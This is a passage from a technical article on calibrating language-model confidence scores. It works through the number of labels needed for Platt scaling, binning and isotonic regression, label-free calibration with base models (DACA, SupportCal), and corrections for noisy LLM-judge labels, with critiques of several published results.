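For Platt scaling, the standard error of the slope helps show whether there are enough labels. In the earlier worked example, a hundred stated confidences gave a slope of 0.70. The sum in the second step of that calculation was 15.15, so the standard error is about 1/√15.15 = 0.26. With ten answers in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.81, too large to be confident even of the slope's sign. With 1,000, it would be 0.08.

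The number of wrong answers matters as much as the total number of labels. At 90% accuracy, each label carries about 36% as much information about the slope as at 50% (0.09/0.25), so estimating the slope equally precisely takes nearly three times as many labels. With eight labels from a model that is 90% accurate, there is a 43% chance that none is a wrong answer, in which case the base-rate predictor outputs 100%.

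Binning needs far more labels. Suppose a model's accuracy rises in a straight line from 30% for its lowest-scoring answers to 70% for its highest, an AUC of 0.63. With B bins holding equal numbers of labels, the excess Brier score is

$$\frac{0.4^2}{12B^2} + \frac{vB}{n}, \qquad v \approx 0.24$$

The first term is the bias from treating all answers in a bin alike, and the second is the variance of the bins' accuracies. The next table gives the excess in thousandths of a Brier point.

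| Map | 30 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 21.7 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| Platt scaling | 15.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 bins | 19.3 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 bins | 40.1 | 12.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 bins | 79.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

With ten bins, the usual default, binning does worse than a constant estimate until there are about 160 labels. The best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of labels. It is 2 with 100 labels, 5 with 1,000 and 10 with about 9,000. Platt scaling does well here partly because its S-shaped curve can almost exactly match a straight line from 30% to 70%. If accuracy rose and then fell as the score increased, two or three bins could do better than Platt scaling with 100 labels.

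Isotonic regression sets its blocks from the data, but it too improves slowly as labels are added. When accuracy rises steadily with the score, its excess Brier score shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of labels. Ten times as many labels cut it by a factor of about 4.6, while Platt scaling's variance falls by a factor of ten.

With few labels, the fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. Isotonic regression assigns 100% to the unbroken run of correct answers with the highest scores. If the true accuracy near the top is 80%, that run averages four answers. With 30 labels, about 13% of new answers would therefore get a forecast of 100%, and a fifth of those would be wrong. With 300 labels, 1.3% of new answers would get that forecast.

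These calculations suggest rough thresholds for choosing a method. Below about 30 labels, only a strongly restricted slope is worth adding to the base rate. From about 30 to several hundred labels, Platt scaling is the natural choice unless a plot shows a hump. Isotonic regression and binning with five or more bins make sense from around a thousand labels. All of these thresholds are higher when the accuracy gap between high and low scores is smaller.

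Experiments that vary the number of labels are scarcer than theoretical results, at least for generated answers. *What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* reports that models that match images to text can be calibrated with only a few samples, with temperature scaling among the methods tested. These models choose from a fixed list of labels. They were the best calibrated in the study after temperature scaling was applied to every model, so they may have needed little more than that one adjustment. Scores for open-ended answers, by contrast, can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong scale.

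### Shrinkage, priors and cross-validation

Shrinkage pulls an estimate from a small sample towards a value chosen beforehand. This adds a little bias but reduces variance by more. If a bin has three labelled answers, all correct, its observed accuracy is 100%. If overall accuracy is 60%, adding five imaginary answers, three of them correct, lowers the estimate to (3 + 3)/8 = 75%. With 300 labelled answers in the bin, the same five would hardly change the estimate.

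Platt scaling, as John Platt described it in 1999, replaces the labels 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. With four of each, the targets become 0.83 and 0.17, so the slope stays finite even if the score perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

A prior on the slope serves the same purpose more flexibly. In the worked example, the first Newton step set the slope to 9.98/15.15 = 0.66. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds 1 to the denominator, which lowers the slope to 0.62. With ten answers in the same proportions, the two sums in that fraction are a tenth as large, and the prior lowers the slope from 0.66 to 0.40.

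When the labels carry little information, the fitted map stays close to the centre of the prior. That centre can be a slope of 0, which gives the base-rate predictor, or a slope of 1 with no intercept, which gives the raw score and is a poor default for an overconfident model. A map fitted on another dataset can also serve as the centre. Forbidding negative slopes prevents accidental reversals but makes a truly reversed score useless, so this constraint needs evidence about the sign from the same model on similar questions.

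Cross-validation can help choose the strength of the prior, or the map itself. It splits the labels into several parts, fits each candidate on all but one part, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. The chosen map is then refitted on all the labels.

Cross-validation cannot make up for a lack of information. For a score with an AUC of 0.70, the true map beats the base rate by 0.064 nats per answer on average, but the difference varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Over 32 answers the standard error is 0.063, about as large as the advantage itself, so choosing among a dozen maps by cross-validation on 32 labels depends mostly on chance. The advantage reaches two standard errors at about 8/I answers, where I is the average advantage in nats per answer. That is roughly 50 answers for an AUC of 0.80, 125 for 0.70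 and 500 for 0.60.

AUC is a particularly bad criterion for leave-one-out cross-validation. Suppose four of eight labelled answers are correct, and a predictor ignores the score and always outputs the fraction correct among the other seven. It gives each correct answer a probability of 3/7 and each wrong answer 4/7. Every wrong answer outranks every correct one, so the predictor appears to have an AUC of 0. Log loss and the Brier score are much less affected by this problem.

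### DACA: a base model in place of labels

Base models tend to be better calibrated than the chat models built from them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* to calibrate chat models without correctness labels. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits a temperature on unlabelled questions to make the chat model's probabilities resemble the base model's.

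1. Give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability each assigns to every option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models prefer the same option.
3. Choose the temperature that minimises the average KL divergence from the base model's probabilities to the chat model's rescaled ones.
4. Apply that temperature to all of the chat model's answers.

The second step is new. Suppose there are two options and the chat model gives A a probability of 95% on two questions. On the first, the base model gives A 70%, and a temperature of 3.5 lowers the chat model's 95% to match. On the second, the base model prefers B and gives A only 40%. No temperature can take the chat model's preferred option below 50%, so the best fit for this question alone is an infinite temperature. Fitting both questions together gives a temperature of 14.7, so the disagreement on the second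 question lowers the fitted confidence in A from 70% to 55%.

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the chat model underconfident. The base model's confidence describes its own answer. When the models disagree, the chat model's answer is more likely to be right than the base model's probabilities suggest, because post-training usually raises accuracy. The paper shows that if the base model is perfectly calibrated and the chat model copies its confidence, the remaining ECE is the disagreement rate times the difference in accuracy on the disagreements. (The printed formula averages that difference over all questions, which counts the disagreement rate twice.) If the models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the chat model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30%, the ECE is 6 percentage points.

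On MMLU, DACA, which uses no labels, cut the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling with labels cut it to 9.8%. A method without labels should not normally beat one with them, but there may have been too few labels here. Both methods fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. If the labelled version used MMLU's standard validation set of about 1,500 questions, it had about 27 labels per temperature. A single temperature for all subjects, or 57 temperatures shrunk towards a common value, would have been a stronger baseline.

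The reference can be the base version of a different model. Using Gemma-3-12B's base version as the reference lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) from 21.2% to 7.0% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. This option is useful for closed models, whose developers rarely release the base version. DACA still needs the chat model's probabilities for the answer options, which some interfaces do not provide.

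The main assumption is that the base model's confidence matches its accuracy on the questions where the two models agree. Calibration over all questions does not guarantee this. For example, the base model might be 70% confident on each of 100 questions and answer 70 correctly. If the chat model gives the same answer on 70 of the 100 questions, and 56 of those shared answers are correct, the base model's accuracy on them is 80%. On the other 30 questions, the base model is right 14 times and the chat model 10 times.

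| | Questions | Base model's confidence | Base model's accuracy | Chat model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 70 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Models disagree | 30 | 70% | 47% | 33% |
| All | 100 | 70% | 70% | 66% |

DACA would push the chat model's confidence on the agreements toward 70%, which is too low, and would probably leave it overconfident on the disagreements. Average confidence would be close to the model's true accuracy of 66% because the two errors nearly cancel. One temperature cannot fix both groups. Agreement with the base model is informative here, and Platt scaling could use it as a second score if a few dozen labels were available.

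### SupportCal: partial weight for disagreements

DACA discards many questions. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that across a group of chat models, the median disagreement rate with the base model was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When they gradually put the discarded questions back at full weight, ECE fell until roughly 40 to 60% of them were included, then rose.

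Their method, also called SupportCal, includes every disagreement but gives it a weight between 0 and 1. It starts from the relative support that a base model r gives the chat model's answer ŷ:

$$u^{(r)} = \frac{p^{(r)}(\hat y)}{\max_k p^{(r)}(k)}$$

A base model's support for the chat model's answer is 1 if the base model also ranks that answer first, and close to 0 if it gives that answer a far lower probability than its own first choice. The weight of a disagreement is the support from the chat model's own base model multiplied by the average support from one to four other base models of similar size. Agreements keep a weight of 1. The temperature is then chosen to minimise the weighted KL divergence from the chat model's own base model.

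In the two-question example, the base model gave A 40% and B 60%, a relative support of 0.67. If the other base models give an average support of 0.6, the disagreement gets a weight of 0.4. The temperature is then 6.3, which lowers the 95% confidence to 61%. This is between DACA's 70% and the 55% that results from giving the disagreement full weight.

SupportCal's best temperature is finite exactly when a weighted sum of differences, one per question, is positive. Each difference is the average of the chat model's logits (the numbers it converts into option probabilities) when weighted by the base model's probabilities, minus their plain average.

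The condition corrects the DACA paper's claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The claim holds for two options but not always for four. For example, suppose the chat model's logits are 2, 1.9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The logits average 1.73 when weighted by the base model's probabilities and 0.98 when unweighted, so a finite temperature is best. Disagreements over two options that the chat model rates almost equally are therefore less harmful than the paper implies, which helps to explain why putting some of them back improved calibration.

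Luo, Lin and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30% of each dataset, without using the labels, and tested it on the rest. They did this for five random splits. The ECEs below, in percentage points, are for seven of the twelve chat models tested on MedMCQA and were obtained using two extra base models.

| Chat model | Raw | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
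| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

SupportCal beat DACA on all twelve models, with an average ECE of 5.07 against 6.65. Gemma 3 4B accounts for a third of the total gain, and without it the average improvement is about 1.2 points. On MathQA, average ECE over seven models fell from 7.79 to 5.70 with one extra base model. Supplementary results on classifying tweet sentiment, where the model picks from a few fixed labels, showed the same pattern.

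Most of the reduction from the raw ECE thus comes from fitting any sensible temperature. The weights add a smaller gain and require running several more models. The choice of those models is also somewhat suspect, because SupportCal picks the combination that gives the chat model's answers the highest average support on disagreements. A larger pool of candidates will therefore tend to produce larger weights, whether or not the answers are right.

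By the formula for the base-rate predictor, at 50% accuracy, labelling about 36 answers and predicting their average would match DACA's ECE of 6.65 points on MedMCQA, and labelling about 62 would match SupportCal's 5.07. This comparison covers only ECE. A temperature keeps most of the information in the raw score, which a constant prediction discards, so the label-free methods should be more useful than the comparison suggests when the score ranks answers well.

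The two approaches are also easy to combine, by using the label-free temperature as the centre of a prior for Platt scaling and then fitting the slope and intercept on the available labels. The result would stay close to the base model's estimate with ten labels, but several hundred would override that estimate, including on tasks where the base model is badly calibrated.

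## Fitting the map when some labels are wrong

Collecting more labels reduces the random variation in a fitted map, but it doesn't help if the judge mislabels some answers. If the judge accepts a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the correct ones, whatever the raw score, then the share of answers it labels correct at score s is, as before,

$$q(s) = b\,m(s) + a\,(1-m(s)) = a + (b-a)\,m(s)$$

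Log loss and the Brier score are lowest when a map predicts the rate at which its training labels equal 1. Those labels now come from the judge, so a flexible map converges to q(s), not to m(s). (Platt scaling converges to the closest S-shaped curve, because it can't level off at a and b.) With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the distortion looks like this:

| True correctness rate | 0% | 30% | 50% | 67% | 95% | 100% |
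|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted probability | 20% | 41% | 55% | 67% | 86.5% | 90% |

The fitted probabilities are too high below 67% and too low above it. The crossing point is a/(1 − b + a). For symmetric noise, which flips every label with the same probability, it is always 50%.

Wrong labels don't change how the answers are ranked as long as b is greater than a, because q(s) then rises with m(s). Someone who has time to check only the least confident tenth of the answers would pick the same ones from either curve. But wrong labels do change which answers pass a fixed threshold. Someone who accepts only answers with a probability above 90% would accept none, because the fitted map never goes higher. Someone who reviews every answer below 40% would review only those with a true correctness rate below 29%.

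More labels from the same judge bring the map closer to q(s), so this error remains. If the true correctness rates are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the ECE settles at about 5 points.

### Correcting the labels

If a and b are known, the distortion is easy to reverse. Hanada and Futami replace the judge's label A, which is 0 or 1, with a corrected label

$$U = \frac{A-a}{b-a}$$

For this judge, U is 1.14 when the judge accepts an answer and −0.29 when it rejects one. Neither number is a probability, but U equals the true label on average. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers, so U averages 1 over them. It also accepts 20% of wrong answers, so U averages 0 over those.

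For histogram binning, the only change is to average U instead of A in each bin. If the judge accepts 11 of the 20 answers in a bin, the corrected accuracy is (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50%. If it accepts 3 of 20, the result is −7%, which Hanada and Futami clip to 0. Isotonic regression can use the corrected labels in the same way, also with clipping at the end.

For temperature and Platt scaling, the corrected label goes into the log loss:

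$$-U\log p-(1-U)\log(1-p)$$

Suppose the map predicts 90%. An accepted answer then has a corrected loss of −0.21, and a rejected one has a loss of 2.93. If the answer is correct, the expected loss is 0.9 × (−0.21) + 0.1 × 2.93 = 0.105, which is −log 0.9. If it is wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 × (−0.21) + 0.8 × 2.93 = 2.30, which is −log 0.1. Both equal the loss the true label would have given, so minimising the corrected loss on enough labels leads to the same map as minimising the ordinary loss on true labels.

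The corrected loss is still convex in the slope and intercept of Platt scaling, so the fitting method barely changes. At the best fit, the predicted probabilities add up to the corrected count of correct answers. If the judge accepts 55 of 100 answers, that count is (55 − 20)/0.7 = 50. But some software rejects targets outside 0 to 1, and small samples can leave no solution. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, the corrected count is −0.86. Probabilities can't add up to a negative number, so the loss keeps falling as the intercept goes to minus infinity. Hanada and Futami limit the parameters to prevent this. A prior on both the slope and the intercept would also work.

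One can also fit the curve a + (b − a)p(s) to the judge's uncorrected labels with ordinary log loss, which makes p(s) an estimate of m(s). This loss is never negative, but it is no longer convex, so the optimization may need several starting points. Hanada and Futami test a version with a separate p for each score bin and get almost the same results as with corrected labels.

A more obvious fix, replacing each label with the probability that the answer is correct given that label, increases the error. If half of the answers are correct, this probability is 82% for an accepted answer and 11% for a rejected one. The new labels then average 75% for correct answers and 25% for wrong ones, so a true correctness rate of 95% is estimated as 72%, compared with 86.5% without any correction. Hanada and Futami show that the new labels have the right average only if the probability also takes the raw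 score into account. That requires an estimate of m(s), the quantity being fitted, so the two have to be estimated together.

### The cost in variance

Dividing by the judge gap magnifies the random variation in the labels. The corrected label at score s has variance q(1 − q)/(b − a)², compared with m(1 − m) for a true label. The ratio of these two variances is the number of noisy labels needed to match one true label. For symmetric noise, it grows quickly:

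| Labels flipped | Judge gap | A true 90% becomes | Noisy labels per true label, where m = 50% | Noisy labels per true label, where m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 82% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 74% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 66% | 6.3 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 58% | 25 | 68 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The correction therefore isn't always worth making. In the earlier example, accuracy rises in a straight line from 30% for the lowest-scoring answers to 70% for the highest. The next table gives the excess Brier score of Platt scaling for that example, in thousandths, when the judge has a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 and both rates are known exactly.

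| Labels used for Platt scaling | 30 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 15.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 19.8 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Judge's labels, corrected | 32.8 | 9.8 | 1.0 |

The uncorrected fit has a bias of 3.7 at every sample size. The correction removes that bias but roughly doubles the variance, so it improves the fit only above about 140 labels. With 30 labels, it makes the fit considerably worse. A smaller judge gap increases both the bias and the variance, so this threshold has to be calculated for each judge.

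In practice, a and b are themselves estimates. If the estimates are â and b̂, the corrected map converges to a curve whose error at true correctness rate m is

$$\frac{(1-m)(a-\hat a)+m(b-\hat b)}{\hat b-\hat a}$$

In the earlier example of 200 answers labelled by both a judge and a person, the estimates were â = 0.15 and b̂ = 0.90, with 95% intervals reaching up to 0.24 for a and down to 0.83 for b. If the true rates were 0.24 and 0.83, the corrected map would be 12 points too high for answers that are always wrong and 9 points too low for answers that are always right. Without correction, the errors would be 24 and 17 points, so even a rough correction removes about half of the distortion here. Adding more judge labels would not reduce the remaining error, because it comes from the estimates of a and b.

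### Using several judges

A majority vote reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The majority of three independent judges with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 mislabels 10.4% of wrong answers and 2.8% of correct ones. The vote is therefore equivalent to a single better judge with a = 0.104 and b = 0.972, and a true 95% chance of being correct appears as 93%. The usual correction applies, using the vote's own error rates.

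Hanada and Futami instead correct each judge's labels separately and take a weighted average of the results. If the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, the best weight for each judge is proportional to 1/v, where

$$v = \frac{(1-\mu)\,a(1-a)+\mu\,b(1-b)}{(b-a)^2}$$

and μ is the model's overall accuracy. At 50% accuracy, a judge with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 has v = 0.26, and one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 has v = 1.31. The weights are then 84% and 16%. The weaker judge adds little, since the combined variance from judge errors is 0.21 instead of 0.26.

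Mistakes that judges share do not bias this average as long as each judge's a and b are right, though they make the weights less than ideal.

### Recalibration with simulated and human errors

Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four tabular datasets, where each row describes a person or an application and the classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels. They then simulated two to four annotators who mislabelled the remaining data at rates between 2% and 30%, estimated those rates from the annotations alone, and fitted the maps. The uncorrected versions used the average of the annotators' labels. The table shows ECE in percentage points, measured against the original labels of separate test rows.

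| Dataset | Raw | Temperature, uncorrected | Temperature, corrected | Platt, uncorrected | Platt, corrected | Binning, uncorrected | Binning, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

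In eleven of the twelve cases, fitting to uncorrected labels made calibration worse than leaving the classifier alone. On ACSIncome, for example, uncorrected Platt scaling nearly doubled the ECE, while the corrected scaling cut it by almost two thirds. Decisions at a threshold of 50% hardly changed. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy stayed between 81.8% and 82.5% for the raw classifiers and for every fitted map, including the badly calibrated ones.

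On MEPS, corrected temperature scaling still raised the ECE, from 10.7 to 12.1. The likely reason is that temperature scaling has no intercept. In a separate simulation with 4,000 examples for fitting, Hanada and Futami also fitted the maps to true labels:

| Map | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 11.4 | 0.129 |
| Temperature, true labels | 6.6 | 0.119 |
| Temperature, corrected labels | 6.6 | 0.119 |
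| Platt, true labels | 0.6 | 0.112 |
| Platt, corrected labels | 1.0 | 0.112 |
| Platt, uncorrected labels | 9.3 | 0.124 |

Corrected temperature scaling performs as well as temperature scaling with true labels, so its remaining error comes from the shape of the map. The Brier scores also show that the gain from corrected Platt scaling doesn't come just from flattening the predictions, which would score much worse.

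The simulated annotators had constant error rates and made independent mistakes, as the correction assumes. Hanada and Futami therefore ran a harder test on CIFAR-10N, in which three people classified each photograph. The raw score was an image model's probability that the photograph showed an animal rather than a vehicle.

| CIFAR-10N | Temperature | Platt | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ECE | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
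| Corrected ECE | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The raw ECE was 2.1, so fitting to the human responses without correction at least doubled it, and the correction reduced it by about three quarters. Uncorrected binning would have looked nearly perfect, with an ECE of 0.5, if it had been measured against the human responses instead of the reference labels. This is better evidence than the simulations, although telling animals from vehicles is an easy task, and people's mistakes on it may have little to do with the model's score.

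The correction can increase the error when the judge's mistakes depend on the score. In the earlier example of a judge that favours high-scoring answers, the judge labelled 85% of the upper half and 35% of the lower half correct, while the true rates were 80% and 40%. Correcting these labelled rates with the judge's overall values, a = 0.15 and b = 0.90, gives 93% and 27%. This raises the error in each half from 5 points to 13. Using separate values of a and b for each half recovers the true rates.

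These tests used tabular data and images, not language models answering questions, as do the experiments with noise-robust temperature scaling and LWCal below. The correction may be riskier for generated answers, because answer length can affect both the score and the judge's label.

### Noise-robust temperature scaling

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) adapts temperature scaling to medical images with unreliable labels. The method uses an estimated noise model to reconstruct what calibration would look like without the noise. One version assumes uniform noise, and another uses a matrix of how often annotators mistake each class for each of the others.

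The uniform case is closely related to the correction above. Suppose there are k classes, and an annotator picks a class at random with probability ε and otherwise gives the true one. Comparing the model's prediction with the annotator's label is then a judge with

$$a = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}, \qquad b = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.2, a is 0.02 and b is 0.82. Predictions that are right 95% of the time match the annotator's labels only 78% of the time. If the model's confidence in them was 95%, ordinary temperature scaling would treat the model as overconfident and raise the temperature. Subtracting a from the match rate and dividing by b − a recovers the true accuracy, (0.78 − 0.02)/0.8 = 95%, so the temperature doesn't need to change.

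When there are many classes, a random label rarely matches a wrong prediction, so uniform noise mostly makes a model look less accurate than it is. A judge of generated answers can err just as much in the other direction by accepting plausible wrong answers. The matrix version can represent this bias between classes, but a single temperature may still fail to correct the map, as on MEPS.

Penso finds that label noise disrupts calibration more than it disrupts classifier training. One explanation is that calibration depends on the probabilities themselves, while a classifier can still choose the right class from distorted probabilities as long as that class remains the most likely.

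### LWCal: trusting the raw score over the label

The methods above need an estimate of the judge's error rates. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, avoid this by giving less weight to labels that contradict the raw score. Their method, loss-weighted calibration or LWCal, works in three steps:

1. Compute the log loss ℓ of each label under the raw probability. An answer with a raw score of 95% and a label of "wrong" has a loss of 3.0, and one with a label of "correct" has a loss of 0.05.
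2. Give each label the weight σ(−(ℓ − M)/(1.48D)), where M is the median loss and D is the median distance from it. Weights below 0.05 are raised to 0.05, so every label keeps some influence.
3. Fit isotonic regression with these weights.

A second version, Gated-LWCal, mixes the calibrated score with the raw score when too many labels contradict the model. The mixing starts when 29% of the labels fall on the other side of 50% from the raw score, and at 41% the method returns the raw score unchanged.

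Liu and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets of 150 to 2,200 rows, using symmetric noise and noise that mostly turned positive labels into negative ones. They trained and calibrated random forests on noisy labels, then tested them on clean ones.

| Noise rate | ECE, raw | ECE, isotonic | ECE, LWCal | Log loss, raw | Log loss, isotonic | Log loss, LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
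| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.700 |

LWCal has the best results up to 30% noise, but at 40% it is worse than the raw score on both measures. Its log loss of 0.700 is slightly higher than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for everything. The gate lowers it to 0.640, which is still worse than the raw score. When the noise is this heavy, Liu and colleagues recommend collecting cleaner labels, modelling the noise or giving up on probability thresholds.

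LWCal's benefit also depends on the type of noise. With symmetric noise, it cut the average ECE from 0.191 to 0.080 and improved log loss. When the noise mostly hid positives, ECE fell only from 0.185 to 0.146, and log loss rose from 0.428 to 0.450. Gated-LWCal did better on this second type of noise, with a log loss of 0.410.

LWCal probably succeeded largely because of how the forests were trained. Flipped training labels pull a forest's probabilities towards the middle, and LWCal's weights push them back out by discounting labels the forest considered unlikely. Language models are usually overconfident instead. When an overconfident model gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, LWCal discounts the "wrong" label, even though the map needs that evidence to correct the overconfidence.

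The earlier worked example of a hundred stated confidences shows how much damage this can do even when every label is correct:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Isotonic | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| 90% | 45% | 47% | 89% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% | 97% |

At 90% stated confidence, a "correct" label gets a weight of 0.64 and a "wrong" label 0.07, so 18 correct answers outweigh 22 wrong ones by almost eight to one. LWCal leaves the average confidence at 83%, although the model is right only 51% of the time. Gated-LWCal would do worse. It would return the raw scores, because all the stated confidences are above 50% and 49% of the labels therefore contradict the model. The method can't distinguish an overconfident model with good labels from a good model with noisy labels, so it seems a poor choice for language-model scores unless there is separate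 evidence that the raw score is nearly calibrated.

### Truth AnChoring with corrupted labels

Unlike the preceding tests, the noise experiments with Truth AnChoring, the small neural network of Srey and colleagues, do use language-model answers. They corrupted 10% to 50% of the labels for Ministral-3-8B and fitted the network without any correction for noise. They reported average changes over ten raw scores, which give the following levels of ECE and AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

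| Labels corrupted | TriviaQA: ECE | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUC | PopQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 27.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 | 35.3 |
| None | 9.6 | 6.4 | 69.9 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 7.4 | 69.0 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 7.7 | 68.6 | 19.7 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 68.3 | 22.7 |
| 40% | 8.1 | 12.1 | 63.8 | 28.3 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 10.9 | 49.7 | 29.7 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that the calibration improvements persist under noisy supervision, but the last row is a reason not to interpret the ECE that way. If corruption means flipping a label, then at 50% corruption a and b are both 0.5 and the judge gap is zero, so the labels are random and no method can learn anything about correctness from them. Yet ECE still falls below the raw level on all three datasets, and on TriviaQA it is lower than with clean labels.

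A constant prediction of 50% would explain these results. A map fitted to coin-toss labels converges to 50% at every score, which is also roughly where the network starts. Its ECE is then the distance between 50% and the model's accuracy. If so, Ministral's accuracy must be about 46% or 54% on TriviaQA, 39% or 61% on SciQ, and 20% or 80% on PopQA.

Srey and colleagues don't report the accuracies, but we can use their raw ECEs to bound them. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a score is overconfident throughout and has an ECE of 75, accuracy is at most 25%.

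| | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECE of any raw score | 47.6 | 58.1 | 74.9 |
| Accuracy can be at most | 52% | 42% | 25% |
| Accuracy implied by a constant 50% | 46% | 39% | 20% |

All three implied accuracies are below their limits and follow the same order. The AUC on SciQ also drops to 49.7, which is chance level, as expected if the map has lost all connection with correctness. This suggests that the corruption flipped labels, a detail the paper omits. Replacing half of the labels with random ones would still have left a judge gap of 0.5, and much of the ranking should have survived.

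The results at lower noise rates are consistent with the same explanation. When a share ε of the labels is flipped, the average prediction moves away from the model's accuracy μ by 2ε|μ − 0.5|, and ECE can't be smaller than that shift. At 20% accuracy, the minimum ECE is 6, 12, 18 and 24 points for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise. The measured ECE on PopQA is 11.1, 19.7, 22.7 and 28.3. On TriviaQA, where accuracy is close to 50%, flipping labels barely moves the average, so ECE hardly reflects the noise.

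On SciQ, AUC falls by less than 2 points with up to 30% label noise, which is consistent with the theory that symmetric noise preserves the ranking. Most of the gain over the raw scores comes from reversing two of them, and learning whether to reverse a score takes much less information than learning a probability. At 40% noise, AUC no longer improves on that of the raw scores.

On TriviaQA, Truth AnChoring also has a worse ECE than a baseline that needs no labels. Predicting 50% for every answer would give an ECE of about 4.3, less than half of the 9.6 that Truth AnChoring reaches with clean labels.

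## Dividing a labelling budget between people and automated judges

Human labels are accurate but cost more than judge labels, which are biased. Suppose a person labels 100 randomly chosen answers, and a language-model judge labels the same 100 and another 2,000. The model's true accuracy μ is 0.7, and the judge accepts a fraction a = 0.2 of wrong answers and b = 0.9 of correct ones. In a typical sample, the person marks 70 answers correct and 30 wrong, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The simplest use of these labels is to estimate μ.

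### Four estimates of one accuracy

The human labels alone give 70/100, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046.

The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Since 70% of all answers are correct, it accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of them, with a standard error of only 0.010 over 2,000 labels. This average is close to the truth only because the judge's two types of error nearly cancel. They don't cancel in a group where only 30% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 41% of the answers there.

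Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the judge's acceptance rate q̂ with error rates estimated from the human labels. The formula is one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\hat q-\hat a}{\hat b-\hat a}$$

Here it gives (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.70. Its approximate variance has one term for each estimated quantity:

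$$\frac{1}{(b-a)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{2000}+\frac{(1-\mu)^2a(1-a)}{30}+\frac{\mu^2b(1-b)}{70}\right]$$

The terms in the bracket are 0.00011, 0.00048 and 0.00063. Dividing their sum by 0.49 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.050, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Nearly all of it comes from having to estimate the two error rates. If a and b were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.015. The formula also wastes information, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that 70 of the 100 answers were correct.

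Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge labels:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat q + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}(C_j-A_j)$$

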